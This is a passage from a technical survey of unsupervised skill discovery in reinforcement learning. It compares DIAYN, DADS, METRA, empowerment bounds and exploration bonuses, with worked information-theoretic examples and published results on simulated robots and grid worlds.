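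Božić and colleagues tried to reproduce these results with the same training settings, after checking their code against the original. They succeeded with the hopper, the pole and the car, but none of the half-cheetah's 50 skills moved it usefully. The robot held a different static pose for each skill, sometimes lying on its back, and the discriminator could tell the poses apart very well. Eysenbach and colleagues had reported that the choice of random seed made little difference, so it is unclear why the results differ. The failed replication at least shows that a high value of the objective doesn't guarantee the running skills that DIAYN became known for.

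*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) attributes DIAYN's variety of behaviour mainly to unguided exploration, and describes mutual information as sorting that behaviour into skills. On this account, if exploration produces only different ways of lying down, the objective can only sort those.

### Reusing the skills

Eysenbach and colleagues tested three uses of the skills. The simplest was to pick the skill with the highest task reward and continue training it on that task. Averaged over five random seeds, this was faster than training from scratch on all three robots, but according to the earlier version of the paper, it didn't change the final reward. The comparison doesn't count the steps spent on reward-free practice, so the method saves effort overall only if that practice takes few resources or serves many tasks.

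The next use was to combine skills. A second policy, the meta-controller, learned which skill to run next:

- **Hurdles:** the half-cheetah had to clear barriers 25 cm high, placed every 3 metres. The meta-controller chose a new skill every 10 steps.
- **Waypoints:** the ant had to visit five points in order at the corners of a square with 4-metre sides. It received one point of reward for coming within half a metre of the correct corner, and the meta-controller chose a new skill every 100 steps.

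On both tasks, DIAYN did better than two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms and an algorithm with an exploration bonus, none of which started with ready-made skills. It did even better on the waypoint task when the discriminator received only the ant's centre of mass as input.

"Diversity Is All You Need" also used the discriminator to imitate demonstrations. Given the states in a demonstration, the discriminator picked the skill most likely to have produced them. The half-cheetah matched three of four demonstrations but failed at a handstand. Over 600 demonstrations on the pole and car problems, DIAYN with 50 skills came closer to the target than three other versions: one with five skills, one with a learned prior and one with a smaller bonus for random actions. This was a fairly easy test, because the demonstrations came from another run of DIAYN and so showed the kind of behaviour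 that DIAYN tends to find.

### DADS

DADS replaces the discriminator with a model, q(s′|s,z), that predicts the next state from the current state and the skill. Sharma and colleagues call this model the skill dynamics.

Each round of training begins with a batch of episodes. For the ant this means 2,000 steps, or about ten skills. The program first fits the skill dynamics to the new transitions. It then calculates a reward for every transition and uses soft actor-critic to improve the policy. The order matters, because the reward depends on the model:

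r = log q(s′|s,z) − log [(1/L) Σ_i q(s′|s,z_i)].

The codes z_1 to z_L come from the prior. The first term is high when the skill's model predicted what happened, and the second lowers the reward if the models for other skills predicted it too.

Suppose a robot has four skills: north, east, south and west. Each moves it in the intended direction 70% of the time and in each of the other directions 10% of the time, and the model has learned these probabilities. Averaged over the skills, every direction has a probability of 0.25. The reward for a step in the intended direction is log₂(0.7 ÷ 0.25) = 1.49 bits, and the reward for a step in any other direction is log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.25) = −1.32 bits. The average reward is 0.64 bits, the same as for the unreliable door skills in the four-door world.

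DADS's emphasis on prediction influenced what the robots learned. The half-cheetah ran in both directions but did not learn to flip, because its landings are hard to predict. The ant rarely turned over. A simulated humanoid, which falls easily, learned several stable ways of walking. Even when skills were evaluated only by the ant's x-y position in both methods, the ant's path varied much less between runs of the same skill under DADS than under DIAYN.

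DADS also worked with continuous codes. For the ant, Sharma and colleagues used a code of two numbers between −1 and 1. As they varied the code gradually, the ant's direction of travel changed smoothly, and its paths were more diverse than those of 20 separate skills.

### Planning over skills

Given a task's reward function, DADS can use the skill dynamics to plan without further training. The planner generates candidate sequences of skill codes and uses the model to predict where each would lead. It scores the predicted states with the task reward, generates new candidates closer to the best ones, and repeats this several times. The agent then runs the first skill of the resulting plan for several steps before planning again.

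Planning over skills makes it easier to look far ahead. When the ant received a reward only on reaching its goal, each plan contained four codes held for 25 steps each, so the planner could look 100 steps ahead by choosing four codes rather than 100 actions.

Sharma and colleagues compared DADS with a leading method that planned over individual actions. The ant had to reach goals up to 15 metres away along each axis, and the score was its average distance from the goal during the episode. The comparison method learned its model from one of three kinds of data: random movement, attempts to reach many goals like those in the test, or attempts to reach the exact test goal. DADS with continuous skills did better than all three versions, although its training used no goals. It also did better than DADS with discrete skills.

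They then compared DADS with goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains one policy that receives the goal as an input. The training goals were up to 10 metres away along each axis, and the test goals were between 5 and 30 metres from the start. With a reward based on distance, the two methods performed similarly on nearby goals. As the goals got further away, the goal-conditioned policy's performance dropped suddenly, while that of DADS declined gradually. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, the goal-conditioned policy failed to navigate. For goals up to about 20 metres away, DADS did about as well with this reward as with the distance reward.

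In the comparison with DIAYN, a meta-controller like the one in the DIAYN experiments failed to reach the goals by combining DIAYN's skills, but succeeded with the skills from DADS. This suggests that reliable skills are easier to combine, since small errors add up when one skill follows another. With DADS skills, the meta-controller eventually did about as well as the planner, but needed 200,000 extra steps of experience for each goal.

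These comparisons favour DADS in one respect, because the skills had been trained to produce different x-y movements and the tasks scored exactly those movements. The results show that predictable skills are useful for navigation when the designer already knows that position will matter. They provide much less evidence about tasks that nobody had in mind during training.

### The methods that overtook them

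In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) compared DIAYN and DADS with newer methods, without giving any of them this kind of help. Their own method, also called METRA, rewards skills for reaching states many steps apart. They implemented it in the same code as DIAYN, DADS and two later skill-discovery methods, and measured how much of each environment the learned skills covered.

METRA had the best coverage in most of the five environments, while DIAYN and DADS left large areas unexplored. When the robots had only camera images as input, METRA was the only method that taught a four-legged robot and a humanoid to move around. Park and colleagues did not run DADS on images, because its model would have had to predict the entire next image at every step. They also froze the skills and trained a meta-controller on five tasks, and METRA came first or close to first on each.

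Park and colleagues were testing their own method, but because the methods shared code, differences in implementation are less likely to explain the results. The lack of an x-y restriction helps explain why DADS did so much worse here than in its original experiments.

Recent work mostly builds on these later methods. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) divides the field into methods that maximize mutual information and methods that maximize distance, and presents maximizing distance as the answer to the limitations of mutual information. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* still uses mutual information, and builds on contrastive methods because of their leading results on URLB, a standard benchmark for reward-free training.

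*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) traces a line from VIC to METRA and then to Contrastive Successor Features, which Zheng and colleagues derived from their analysis of METRA. The paper's system, Wayfarer, drops the separate practice stage and learns its options while playing for reward, so the task influences which options it discovers.

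## How skill information relates to empowerment

Papers on skill discovery often describe their objective as empowerment. Skill information, a closely related quantity, describes an agent's current skills. Empowerment is the most information that any choice of behaviour could carry from the agent's current situation, so it describes that situation rather than the skills the agent has.

### The original definition

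Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treated an agent's actions as a message and its later sensor reading as the signal that arrives. Starting in state s₀, the agent commits to a sequence of n actions, A, and then reads its sensors, which show S_n. The n-step empowerment of s₀ is

E_n(s₀) = max over p(A) of I(A; S_n | s₀).

In information theory, this maximum is the capacity of the channel from actions to sensors. The environment determines the probability of each sensor reading after each action sequence. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* (2025) emphasizes that the maximization varies only the distribution over action sequences.

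In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. Suppose that in the four-door world, an agent in the hall must take a door. In rooms A, B and C it can stay or walk back to the hall, but in room D it can only stay. With one action, its empowerment is 2 bits in the hall, 1 bit in rooms A, B and C, and 0 bits in room D. With two actions from the hall, it is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, because the agent can also end up back in the hall. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, note that in a deterministic grid world, empowerment grows only logarithmically with the number of actions, n. It jumps when n becomes large enough for the agent to reach something new, such as an object it can move.

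An effect counts toward an agent's empowerment only if the agent's own sensors register it. In an example from the 2005 paper, a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but this ability adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive any result. Klyubin and colleagues also allow outcome variables other than the final sensor reading, such as the whole sequence of readings.

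The definition of empowerment assumes that the agent picks its actions independently of everything else. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't distinguish influence from correlation by itself. If a robot runs its "go indoors" skill whenever it rains, the skill carries information about the weather without affecting it. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues rule this out by selecting actions with a source of randomness unconnected to the rest of the system. In skill discovery, the random draw of z at the start of an episode serves the same purpose.

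### From action sequences to skills

The definition allows the message to be a whole policy, including one that reacts to each new state, as well as a fixed list of actions. Let S be the chosen outcome variable and Π the class of policies the agent could run. The empowerment of s₀ for that class is the largest value of I(S;Z|s₀) over all skill priors and all sets of skills from Π. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) defines empowerment this way, with S as the state in which the skill ends.

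A skill code can affect the outcome only through the policy it selects. For the same start, outcome variable and class of policies, this gives

variational lower bound ≤ I(S;Z|s₀) ≤ E_Π(s₀).

The second inequality becomes an equality when the skills and the prior are jointly optimal and there are enough codes. Having as many codes as there are possible outcomes is always enough.

One-step empowerment in the hall is 2 bits. If skills 1 and 2 go through doors A and B, and skills 3 and 4 both go through C, a uniform prior over skills gives 1.5 bits of skill information. The best prior for these skills makes the three rooms equally likely and gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which is still below empowerment because no skill uses door D. If skill 4 goes through D instead, the information can reach 2 bits, but only with a uniform prior.

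### What breaks the equality

Gregor and colleagues' three skills, the last two of which lead to the same state, carry 0.918 bits under a fixed uniform prior and 1 bit under the best prior. Blahut's algorithm, which Klyubin and colleagues recommend for computing capacity, can find the best prior. It multiplies each skill's probability by 2 to the power of the divergence, in bits, between that skill's outcomes and the average outcomes, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Under the uniform prior, the divergence is log₂ 3 for the first skill and log₂ 1.5 for each of the others. The new weights are therefore in the ratio 3 : 1.5 : 1.5, and the probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. One round is enough here, but noisy channels usually take many. Under the optimal prior, every skill in use has the same divergence, which also gives capacity a worst-case interpretation.

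The loss shrinks quickly as the number of codes grows. With 51 equally likely skills and two reachable states, 25 skills can lead to one state and 26 to the other, which gives 0.9997 bits of information. With a continuous code, the policy can divide the range of z in any proportion, so a uniform prior need not cause any loss. Kwon points out a more serious drawback of a short list, which is that the number of skills caps the information. Fifty skills can carry at most 3.9 nats, while implicit VIC reached 6.0 nats in the noise-free four-room grid.

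A policy restricted to actions fixed in advance may control much less than one that can react. A network too small to represent the best skills has a similar effect. An extra term in the objective, such as DIAYN's bonus for random actions, does too, because the skills that maximize the combined objective may not maximize the information.

**A loose bound.** A poor discriminator lowers the measured value, and can also steer training away from better skills.

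**Averaging over start states.** Suppose the left button leads to room A and the right button to room B from one starting point, and the reverse from another. An agent that knows where it started has 1 bit of control over which room it reaches. If it can't tell the two equally likely starts apart, each button leads to each room half the time, so it has no control. Klyubin and colleagues state the general rule that calculating empowerment separately for each state and averaging the results never gives less than calculating it once for the whole distribution of starts.

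In *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) prove that an agent that compresses its observations before acting on them has the highest average empowerment when the compressed version keeps everything relevant to predicting the next observation. Merging situations that call for different actions cannot raise average empowerment.

Average empowerment can also hide large differences between starting locations. An agent that starts half its episodes in the hall and half in room D has an average one-step empowerment of 1 bit, although its empowerment is not 1 bit in either location.

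Skill information and empowerment must also use the same outcome variable to be comparable. Campos and colleagues study a variant of VIC that fixes the prior over skills and scores every visited state. Its value can't be compared with the original empowerment because the original considers only the final sensor reading.

### Acting blindly and reacting

Klyubin and colleagues' standard definition of empowerment is open-loop, and they note that a version with feedback is possible but harder to compute. In a deterministic world with a known starting state, feedback doesn't change which final states the agent can reach, because the agent could plan the same actions in advance.

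When outcomes are random, an agent that reacts to what it observes can have more empowerment than an open-loop agent, which fixes its actions in advance. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and after it commits to a plan, a coin toss decides which button leads to room A and which to room B. A lamp shows the result until the agent presses a button. An open-loop agent reaches each room half the time whatever it planned, so its empowerment over the choice of room is zero. An agent that looks at the lamp can choose its room every time, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

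Closed-loop policies that can depend on elapsed time or past actions include every open-loop plan, so empowerment over these policies is never lower than over open-loop plans. Policies that depend only on the current state lack this guarantee, because they can't go left on the first visit to a place and right on the second.

Gregor and colleagues built a "dangerous" grid world in which the difference is large. A narrow corridor leads into an open square laid out like a chessboard. Only left and right moves are safe on squares of one colour, and only up and down moves are safe on the other. Any other action sends the agent to a corner of the corridor, where it remains stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was, so an agent that doesn't observe where it is soon loses track of the colour of its square and eventually makes an unsafe move.

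Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact open-loop empowerment of each location for sequences of one to six actions. It was highest in the corridor and low in the open square, where it fell as the sequences got longer. But their closed-loop agent learned options that took it safely to different parts of the square. They argue that closed-loop empowerment there grows quadratically with the length of the option. The number of reachable states grows quadratically, so empowerment in bits grows logarithmically.

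They also trained open-loop and closed-loop agents in ordinary grids where a random push followed every step. The last two columns give the measured information as an equivalent number of states.

| Environment | Grid size | Option length | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 6×6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open grid | 6×6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open grid | 10×10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
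| Open grid | 10×10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms | 9×9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Four rooms | 15×15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms | 25×25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the largest grid, reacting to the pushes raised the figure almost tenfold. Noise still reduced the number of states the closed-loop agent reached, which was about 403 in the same grid without noise. Doubling the option length hardly helped the open-loop agent, because the extra steps also brought extra pushes.

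### Using control and seeking it

The phrase "maximize empowerment" is used for two different agents. The first learns to use the control available from a given starting state s₀ by changing its skills, and perhaps its prior over them, to raise I(S;Z|s₀). The second learns a policy for moving to states where empowerment is high, with E(s) as the reward for being in state s.

In the four-door world, the two agents treat door D differently. The agent that learns skills from the hall needs room D as one of its four destinations, because without it the information falls from 2 bits to 1.58. It therefore locks itself in room D in a quarter of its episodes, and loses nothing as long as the environment resets afterwards. An agent rewarded for one-step empowerment avoids room D, where its reward would stay at zero forever. It does best by moving back and forth between the hall and one of the other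 rooms.

Klyubin and colleagues described two ways to raise empowerment in their 2005 paper. The agent can move to places where its actions have more distinguishable effects, or it can change its sensors and actuators, for instance through evolution. Learning skills instead leaves empowerment unchanged and brings skill information closer to it.

An agent that seeks empowered states usually needs to learn skills to estimate how much control each state offers. Gregor and colleagues argue that the agent should prefer states where it expects to have the most control after learning, rather than states where its present skills work best. Otherwise it would favour familiar places. Its choice also depends on how it measures control. In the dangerous grid world, it would retreat to the corridor if it followed open-loop estimates, but stay in the square if it followed closed-loop ones.

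*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes how, in a deterministic world, the second agent heads for the state from which it can reach the most future states within a set number of actions. Klyubin and colleagues report that in simple grid worlds, empowerment draws an agent towards objects it can manipulate. These findings don't automatically apply to agents trained to learn skills. Levy and colleagues set aside the use of empowerment as a reward, and their experiments concern only the size of the learned skill set. An agent's success at learning many skills is therefore not in itself evidence that it has an incentive to gain power.

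### When chance chooses the outcome

The term for chance events that Kwon added to implicit VIC is a sum over the steps of the trajectory:

log p(next state | history, action, final state) − log p(next state | history, action).

The term is large when a chance event was necessary for reaching the final state, and it accumulates over long trajectories.

Suppose there are three doors leading to three rooms. One door locks at random, and the agent sees which before choosing at random between the other two. The outcome variable is the room it enters. Three quantities then come apart:

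- The original implicit reward is log₂ (1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit, because the lock and the final room together reveal the agent's choice.
- Kwon's correction adds log₂ (½ ÷ ⅓) = 0.58 bits for the lock. The total is 1.58 bits, the entropy of the final room.
- The best closed-loop skills carry only 0.67 bits. Each has a favourite room, which it reaches two thirds of the time, and a second choice for when that door is locked.

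The same order holds in general. With exact probabilities, the average original reward is at least as large as the information carried by any skill code that produces the same behaviour, and the correction can only increase that average.

This also affects the comparison between open-loop and closed-loop agents. Gregor and colleagues used the implicit method in noisy grids, so the closed-loop figures could overstate how many states the agent could choose to reach. The open-loop figures don't have this problem, because those networks received only the start and end states. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction agrees with the theory and with the results from the dangerous grid world.

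Kwon's correction also has practical drawbacks. One version requires the number of possible states in advance. The other approximates the transitions with a mixture of ten Gaussians, whose width Kwon had to set by trial and error. Neither version gives a lower bound on the information, and the estimates are reliable only if the learned transition models are accurate.

### Tighter bounds

Andrew Levy and his co-authors have done much of the recent work on closing the gap between measured skill information and empowerment. *Learning Large Skillsets in Stochastic Settings with Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) objects mainly that methods such as VIC and DIAYN judge new skills with a discriminator trained on old ones.

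Suppose that two equally likely skills both lead to room A. The discriminator learns to give each a probability of 0.5 there, and since it has no training data from room B, it might give 0.5 there too. If skill 2 were changed to lead to room B, the mutual information between skill and room would be 1 bit, but the score under the old discriminator would still be 0 bits. Training therefore doesn't reward the change. If the discriminator happens to give skill 1 a higher probability in room B, the change lowers the score.

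Levy and colleagues instead train a discriminator for each candidate policy before scoring it. The program chooses all the weights of the policy network at once and receives the resulting bound as the reward, rather than rewarding individual actions. Predicting the effect of changing thousands of weights together would be too hard, so a separate network estimates the effect of changing each weight while the others stay the same. The program combines these estimates to adjust the policy. The method also learns the width of the skill prior.

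Levy and colleagues tested the new method in a four-room environment where, after every action, the agent moves to the corresponding position in a randomly chosen room. The agent therefore controls only its position within a room. The new method reached 5.1 nats, equivalent to about 164 skills, while VIC reached 0.2 nats. A goal-reaching method reached 0.3 nats, even though they gave it the set of reachable states. When they added an object that the agent could move, the new method reached 8.7 nats, or about 6,000 skills.

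Levy and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in their 2025 paper by running their method a second time with a discriminator that didn't depend on the candidate policy, leaving the rest unchanged. Both versions used a fixed uniform prior, and each skill lasted seven actions. The table gives the lower bound on the information about the final observation, in nats. The last column is for Contrastive Successor Features (CSF), which Zheng and colleagues derived from METRA.

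| Environment | Tighter bound | Same method, looser bound | VIC | DIAYN | CSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square room | 8.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Square room with noisy readings | 7.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Square room seen as an image | 5.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Square room seen as a noisy image | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Crossing hallways | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
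| Pushing an object | 6.4 | 2.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

In the plain square room, the 3.9-nat difference means the tighter bound led to about 49 times as many skills. Levy and colleagues argue that loose bounds are a key reason earlier methods performed inconsistently and many researchers added bonus terms to mutual information or abandoned it for measures of distance. The comparison between the first two columns supports this argument, because little besides the bound changed.

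The columns for the older methods are weaker evidence. DIAYN trains on every visited state, while the table's scores use only the final observation. A negative bound also shows that the discriminator was poor, but the agent may still have had skills.

The main obstacle to wider use is the amount of computation required. Scoring each candidate takes many trials, so the method needs a simulator or a learned model of the environment. It also needs a discriminator and an estimator for every weight in the policy. The environments in the 2025 experiments all have only a few underlying dimensions. The experiments left out the simulated ant and humanoid, partly to save computation.

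*Latent-Predictive Empowerment* removes the need for a full simulator. Its model predicts a compact code for the final state of an action sequence instead of the complete observation. The objective rewards skills whose predicted codes differ and subtracts a penalty when different codes correspond to the same real state. In the random four-room environment, the method reached 6.5 nats, compared with 5.1 with the simulator. With the movable object, it reached 8.6 nats, compared with 8.7 with the simulator.

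These skills are open-loop, but this doesn't contradict the findings of Gregor and colleagues, because the random changes of room don't alter the agent's position within the room and the agent therefore has nothing to correct. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the method may measure longer-term empowerment poorly, especially in very random environments.

The earlier *Hierarchical Empowerment* (Levy, Rammohan and colleagues, 2023) extended the time horizon. Each skill was a target position, and the agent learned the prior, a box of targets that grew as long as the agent could reach the positions inside it. A second level of the agent used the first level's targets as its actions, and further levels worked the same way. If each level makes up to n choices, k levels can cover n^k basic actions.

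With four levels, a simulated ant learned to reach targets throughout an 800×800 area, and the longest journeys took more than 13 minutes. The paper compares this with areas of 4×4 for DIAYN and 30×30 for DADS. The result shows that an agent can have far more long-range control than earlier methods found, but only over the position of the ant's torso, which the designers had chosen as the outcome for the skills to control. The training also used a simulator, and the box-shaped prior fails where large areas are unreachable, as in a maze.

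## Why trivial skills can maximize the objective

An agent can have high skill information and still do nothing useful, as the static poses of Božić and colleagues' half-cheetah showed. Static poses may score as high on the objective as useful skills, so that even a perfect training method could end with poses. Or useful skills may score higher, but training fails to find them. Campos and colleagues draw this distinction and concentrate on failures of training. Both problems occur in practice, and fixing one often doesn't fix the other.

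### The ceiling on information

With N skills, the information H(Z) − H(Z|S) never exceeds log N, because H(Z|S) can't be negative. The skills reach this maximum when the running skill can be identified from every state, even if the states are very similar.

If a robot has 16 equally likely skills and each leads reliably to its own pose, the mutual information between skills and poses is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, even if neighbouring poses are only one centimetre apart. It is still 4 bits if the skills lead instead to separate destinations ten metres apart, so a robot that has learned the poses cannot increase the objective by learning to travel.

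Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, without a bonus for random actions, two skills in a grid reach the objective's maximum of log 2 if one covers the top half and the other covers the bottom half. The proof relies only on the halves not overlapping, so it also works for two skills that each stay in a different cell. They acknowledge that a slight difference in states can make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse, which is why they added the bonus.

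Adding skills raises the maximum possible mutual information but doesn't necessarily make the robot travel far. One square metre has room for 10,000 positions spaced a centimetre apart, enough to give each of 10,000 skills its own position and reach 13.3 bits.

### Relabelling the states

The ceiling doesn't depend on the distance between states because mutual information doesn't change when we relabel them. Let f be an invertible function, which gives every state its own new label. Anyone who knows f(s) can work out s, so p(z|f(s)) = p(z|s) and I(f(S);Z) = I(S;Z).

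Multiplying every coordinate by 1,000 is one such function, and it turns a centimetre between positions into ten metres. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) concludes that, because of this invariance, the objective has infinitely many optima. Training then tends to settle on the one easiest to reach, which is usually a set of simple, static skills.

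Continuous codes have the same problem. In a common version of DIAYN, the discriminator predicts the code as μ(s), and the reward is −½‖z − μ(s)‖² plus a constant, so it is highest when the prediction is exact. Since μ is a neural network, it can map slight changes in a robot's joint angles to the whole range of z.

When a robot's final position is noisy, moving the skills' targets farther apart increases the mutual information, but only over a short range. Suppose two equally likely skills aim for different points on a line, and the final position has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The mutual information between skill and final position is 0.49 bits if the points are 2 cm apart, 0.91 bits at 4 cm and 0.99 bits at 6 cm. Increasing the distance from 6 cm to ten metres would add less than 0.01 bits.

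### Robots that barely move

Park and colleagues measured how far from their initial state simulated robots finished an episode. The half-cheetah and the ant finished closer to that state with DIAYN and DADS than with a random policy. The ant mostly learned to hold different poses. In a separate test, a meta-controller used the half-cheetah's skills to clear hurdles. It did worse as the DIAYN and DADS skills were trained longer, which suggests that insufficient training was not the problem.

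Park and colleagues attribute the decline to a preference for predictable skills. A moving robot can accidentally enter a state that the discriminator associates with another skill, while a robot holding a pose rarely does. When the objective is near its maximum, this small gain in reliability can be the only improvement left for training to make.

They were testing their own method, which rewards distance travelled, but *Direct then Diffuse* (2021) reports something similar. It trained DIAYN with 20 skills on the ant and showed the discriminator only the ant's x-y position, so poses could not count as different skills. The ant learned to take a few steps and then hover near the place it had reached. The discriminator could tell the 20 skills apart even though the ant left most of its surroundings unexplored. Choosing position as the outcome variable changed which trivial skills the ant learned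 but did not remove the ceiling on the objective. Methods such as METRA address the ceiling by adding a measure of distance to the objective.

### Why new states give a low reward

Training can also stop before it reaches the ceiling. Suppose 14 of the 16 skills each have their own spot in a room, while the last two share a corner. The discriminator gives each of those two a probability of ½ there, so each earns log₂ (½ ÷ 1/16) = 3 bits per step. The other skills earn 4 bits each, so the average is 3.875 bits.

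If one of the two moved to an empty room next door, all 16 could earn 4 bits per step. However, the discriminator has no data from that room, and if it gives every skill the same probability there, the reward is log₂ (1/16 ÷ 1/16) = 0. Moving therefore lowers the skill's reward from 3 bits per step to 0 at first, and reinforcement learning makes the move less likely. The reward stays at zero unless the skill visits the room often enough for the discriminator to learn that no other skill goes there.

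Gregor and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2016, writing that variational intrinsic control seems to "fail to push into new state regions". This was one of their reasons for developing the implicit version.

Assuming exact estimates of the distributions that the agent's behaviour produces, Campos and colleagues show that the problem affects both forms of the objective. The reverse form gives a reward of 0 in a new state, as in the example above. In the forward form, the reward depends on the ratio of a state's likelihood under the current skill to its average likelihood under all skills. In a new state, both likelihoods approach zero together, so their ratio approaches 1 and the reward again approaches 0. Adding an "unfamiliar" category to the discriminator would lower the reward further, without limit, because the probability of the true skill would approach zero.

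The uniform guess is an assumption, and real networks often extrapolate instead. In one of Campos and colleagues' mazes, the reverse-form discriminator divided the space into regions that extended into areas the agent had never visited. A skill could have earned the full reward in the unvisited part of its region, but it already earned that much nearby. The reward ceiling alone is therefore enough to explain why the agent stayed where it was in that maze.

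A related loop can stall training at the start. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) points out that the policy initially behaves much the same for every code. The discriminator then receives similar behaviour with different labels and can't learn to separate the skills, so its reward gives the policy no information about how to make them differ.

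### Separating exploration from skill learning

Campos and colleagues tested the two forms in two-dimensional mazes. The agent could observe its position but not the walls, and it learned ten skills in episodes of 50 steps. They tested the reverse form using DIAYN without its bonus for random actions, and the forward form using a simplified version of DADS.

In a 10×10 maze with narrow passages, most skills learned with either form went to different parts of the first room. Neither form produced skills that reached beyond the area an untrained policy visited by chance. In a corridor, moving the starting point from the centre to the left section completely changed the skills learned with both forms. The choice of form therefore did little to help exploration.

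Their alternative, Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), has three stages:

1. **Explore:** collect states from across the environment, ideally spread evenly.
2. **Discover:** train a network to compress these states into ten codes and reconstruct them. This gives a model q(s|z) of the states that belong to each code.
3. **Learn:** train the policy with the reward log q(s|z).

The reward in the last stage is fixed, so a state's reward no longer depends on whether the skills have already visited it. Campos and colleagues chose the forward form because the reverse form would give the full reward everywhere in a skill's region and none elsewhere. Such a reward is hard to find, and it lets a skill wander unpredictably within its region.

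Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL) used State Marginal Matching for its first stage, which trains a policy to visit all states equally often. In a 5×5 maze, EDL's skills spread over the whole maze, while those from the two earlier approaches never reached the right side. In the corridor, states collected from one starting point could be used to learn similar skills from the other. In a tree-shaped maze, when EDL was given only states from the right side, all ten of its skills went to that side.

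SMM could not explore the maze with narrow passages, so Campos and colleagues supplied evenly spread states themselves. Even then, policies often got stuck, because the reward counted a state as close to its target even when a wall separated them. EDL covered this maze only with an additional technique for escaping such traps. This result assumes that the exploration problem is already solved. On simulated robots, Park and colleagues found that the exploration used in EDL was not enough to produce large, consistent movements.

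Campos and colleagues describe EDL as optimizing the same objective as earlier methods. Ten distinguishable skills in the first room already carry log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten skills, so covering the rest of the maze cannot raise the mutual information. EDL covers it because the first stage specifies which states the skills should cover. EDL removes the penalty for new states, but it avoids trivial skills only if the chosen states are spread widely enough.

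### Rewarding disagreement between discriminators

*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) keeps exploration and skill learning together. Strouse and colleagues observe that a discriminator can be uncertain either because several skills visit the same state or because it has too little data. The usual reward is low in both cases, even though the policy should avoid overlap between skills and seek out states where data is lacking.

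Their method, DISDAIN, trains several discriminators from different random starting values. It adds a bonus equal to the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. Suppose there are two discriminators. In the corner that two skills share, each discriminator assigns both skills a probability of ½. The average prediction and the separate predictions all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the bonus is 0. In the empty room, one discriminator may assign a probability of 1 to skill 3 while the other assigns a probability of 1 to skill 9. The average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but the separate predictions have an entropy of 0, so the bonus is 1 bit.

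Strouse and colleagues derive the bonus as the information that learning the true skill would give about the discriminator's parameters. Once the discriminators have enough data about a state, their predictions agree and the bonus disappears.

The first test of DISDAIN used a four-room grid with 104 cells. The agent started in a corner and could reach 103 of the cells in its 20 steps. It had 128 skill codes, and the discriminators received only the final state. Without a bonus, the agent never learned more than 30 effective skills (2 raised to the average reward in bits) and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN, it learned about three times as many, and the best runs reached about 90. These figures come from the best 10 of 20 runs for each method. Using several discriminators without the bonus helped only slightly.

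A simple bonus for rarely visited cells worked about as well as DISDAIN in this grid, so the benefit there came from exploration in general. Counting visits is impractical in Atari games, where the state is an image, so Strouse and colleagues compared DISDAIN with random network distillation, a standard novelty bonus for such cases, across 57 games. DISDAIN increased the number of effective skills, while the novelty bonus didn't help at any weight and harmed skill learning at larger ones. The Atari results are better evidence than the grid results that a bonus designed specifically for skill discovery is useful.

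*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) objects that the bonus runs out. If a few skills reach a new area first, the discriminators' predictions there soon agree, and the other skills get no bonus for going there. Strouse and colleagues see the fading as an advantage, since a bonus that disappears doesn't distort the final objective. Whether the bonus lasts long enough depends on how quickly the skills spread.

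DISDAIN does not remove the ceiling on mutual information. The four-room grid had fewer cells than there were skill codes, so the agent could increase the information only by reaching more cells. With 16 codes, each skill could have had its own cell in the first room, which has about 25 cells. That would have achieved the full 4 bits and left the agent with no lasting incentive to leave the room.

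### Which skills get practice

A learned skill prior creates a different problem. Suppose 4 of 16 skills are perfectly recognizable, while the other 12 all do the same thing. With a uniform prior, the mutual information is 1.31 bits. The prior that maximizes it treats the 12 identical skills as one, giving each recognizable skill a probability of 1/5 and each of the others 1/60. This raises the mutual information to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

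This prior is optimal for the skills as they are now, but it gives the weaker ones just over a quarter of the practice they would get under a uniform prior. This leads to the collapse that Eysenbach and colleagues avoided by fixing DIAYN's prior. They compare it to the Matthew effect, in which those who already have the most gain the most. The collapse comes from judging skills by their current quality before they have had enough practice. It doesn't come from the objective, since 16 distinct skills would carry 4 bits.

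Fixing a uniform prior prevents the collapse, but it can waste information when there are more skills than reachable outcomes, as in the earlier example of three skills that lead to two states. *Direct then Diffuse* points out that removing the redundant skill recovers the lost information. Under a uniform prior, the agent also practices skills that have stopped improving as often as those that could still improve.

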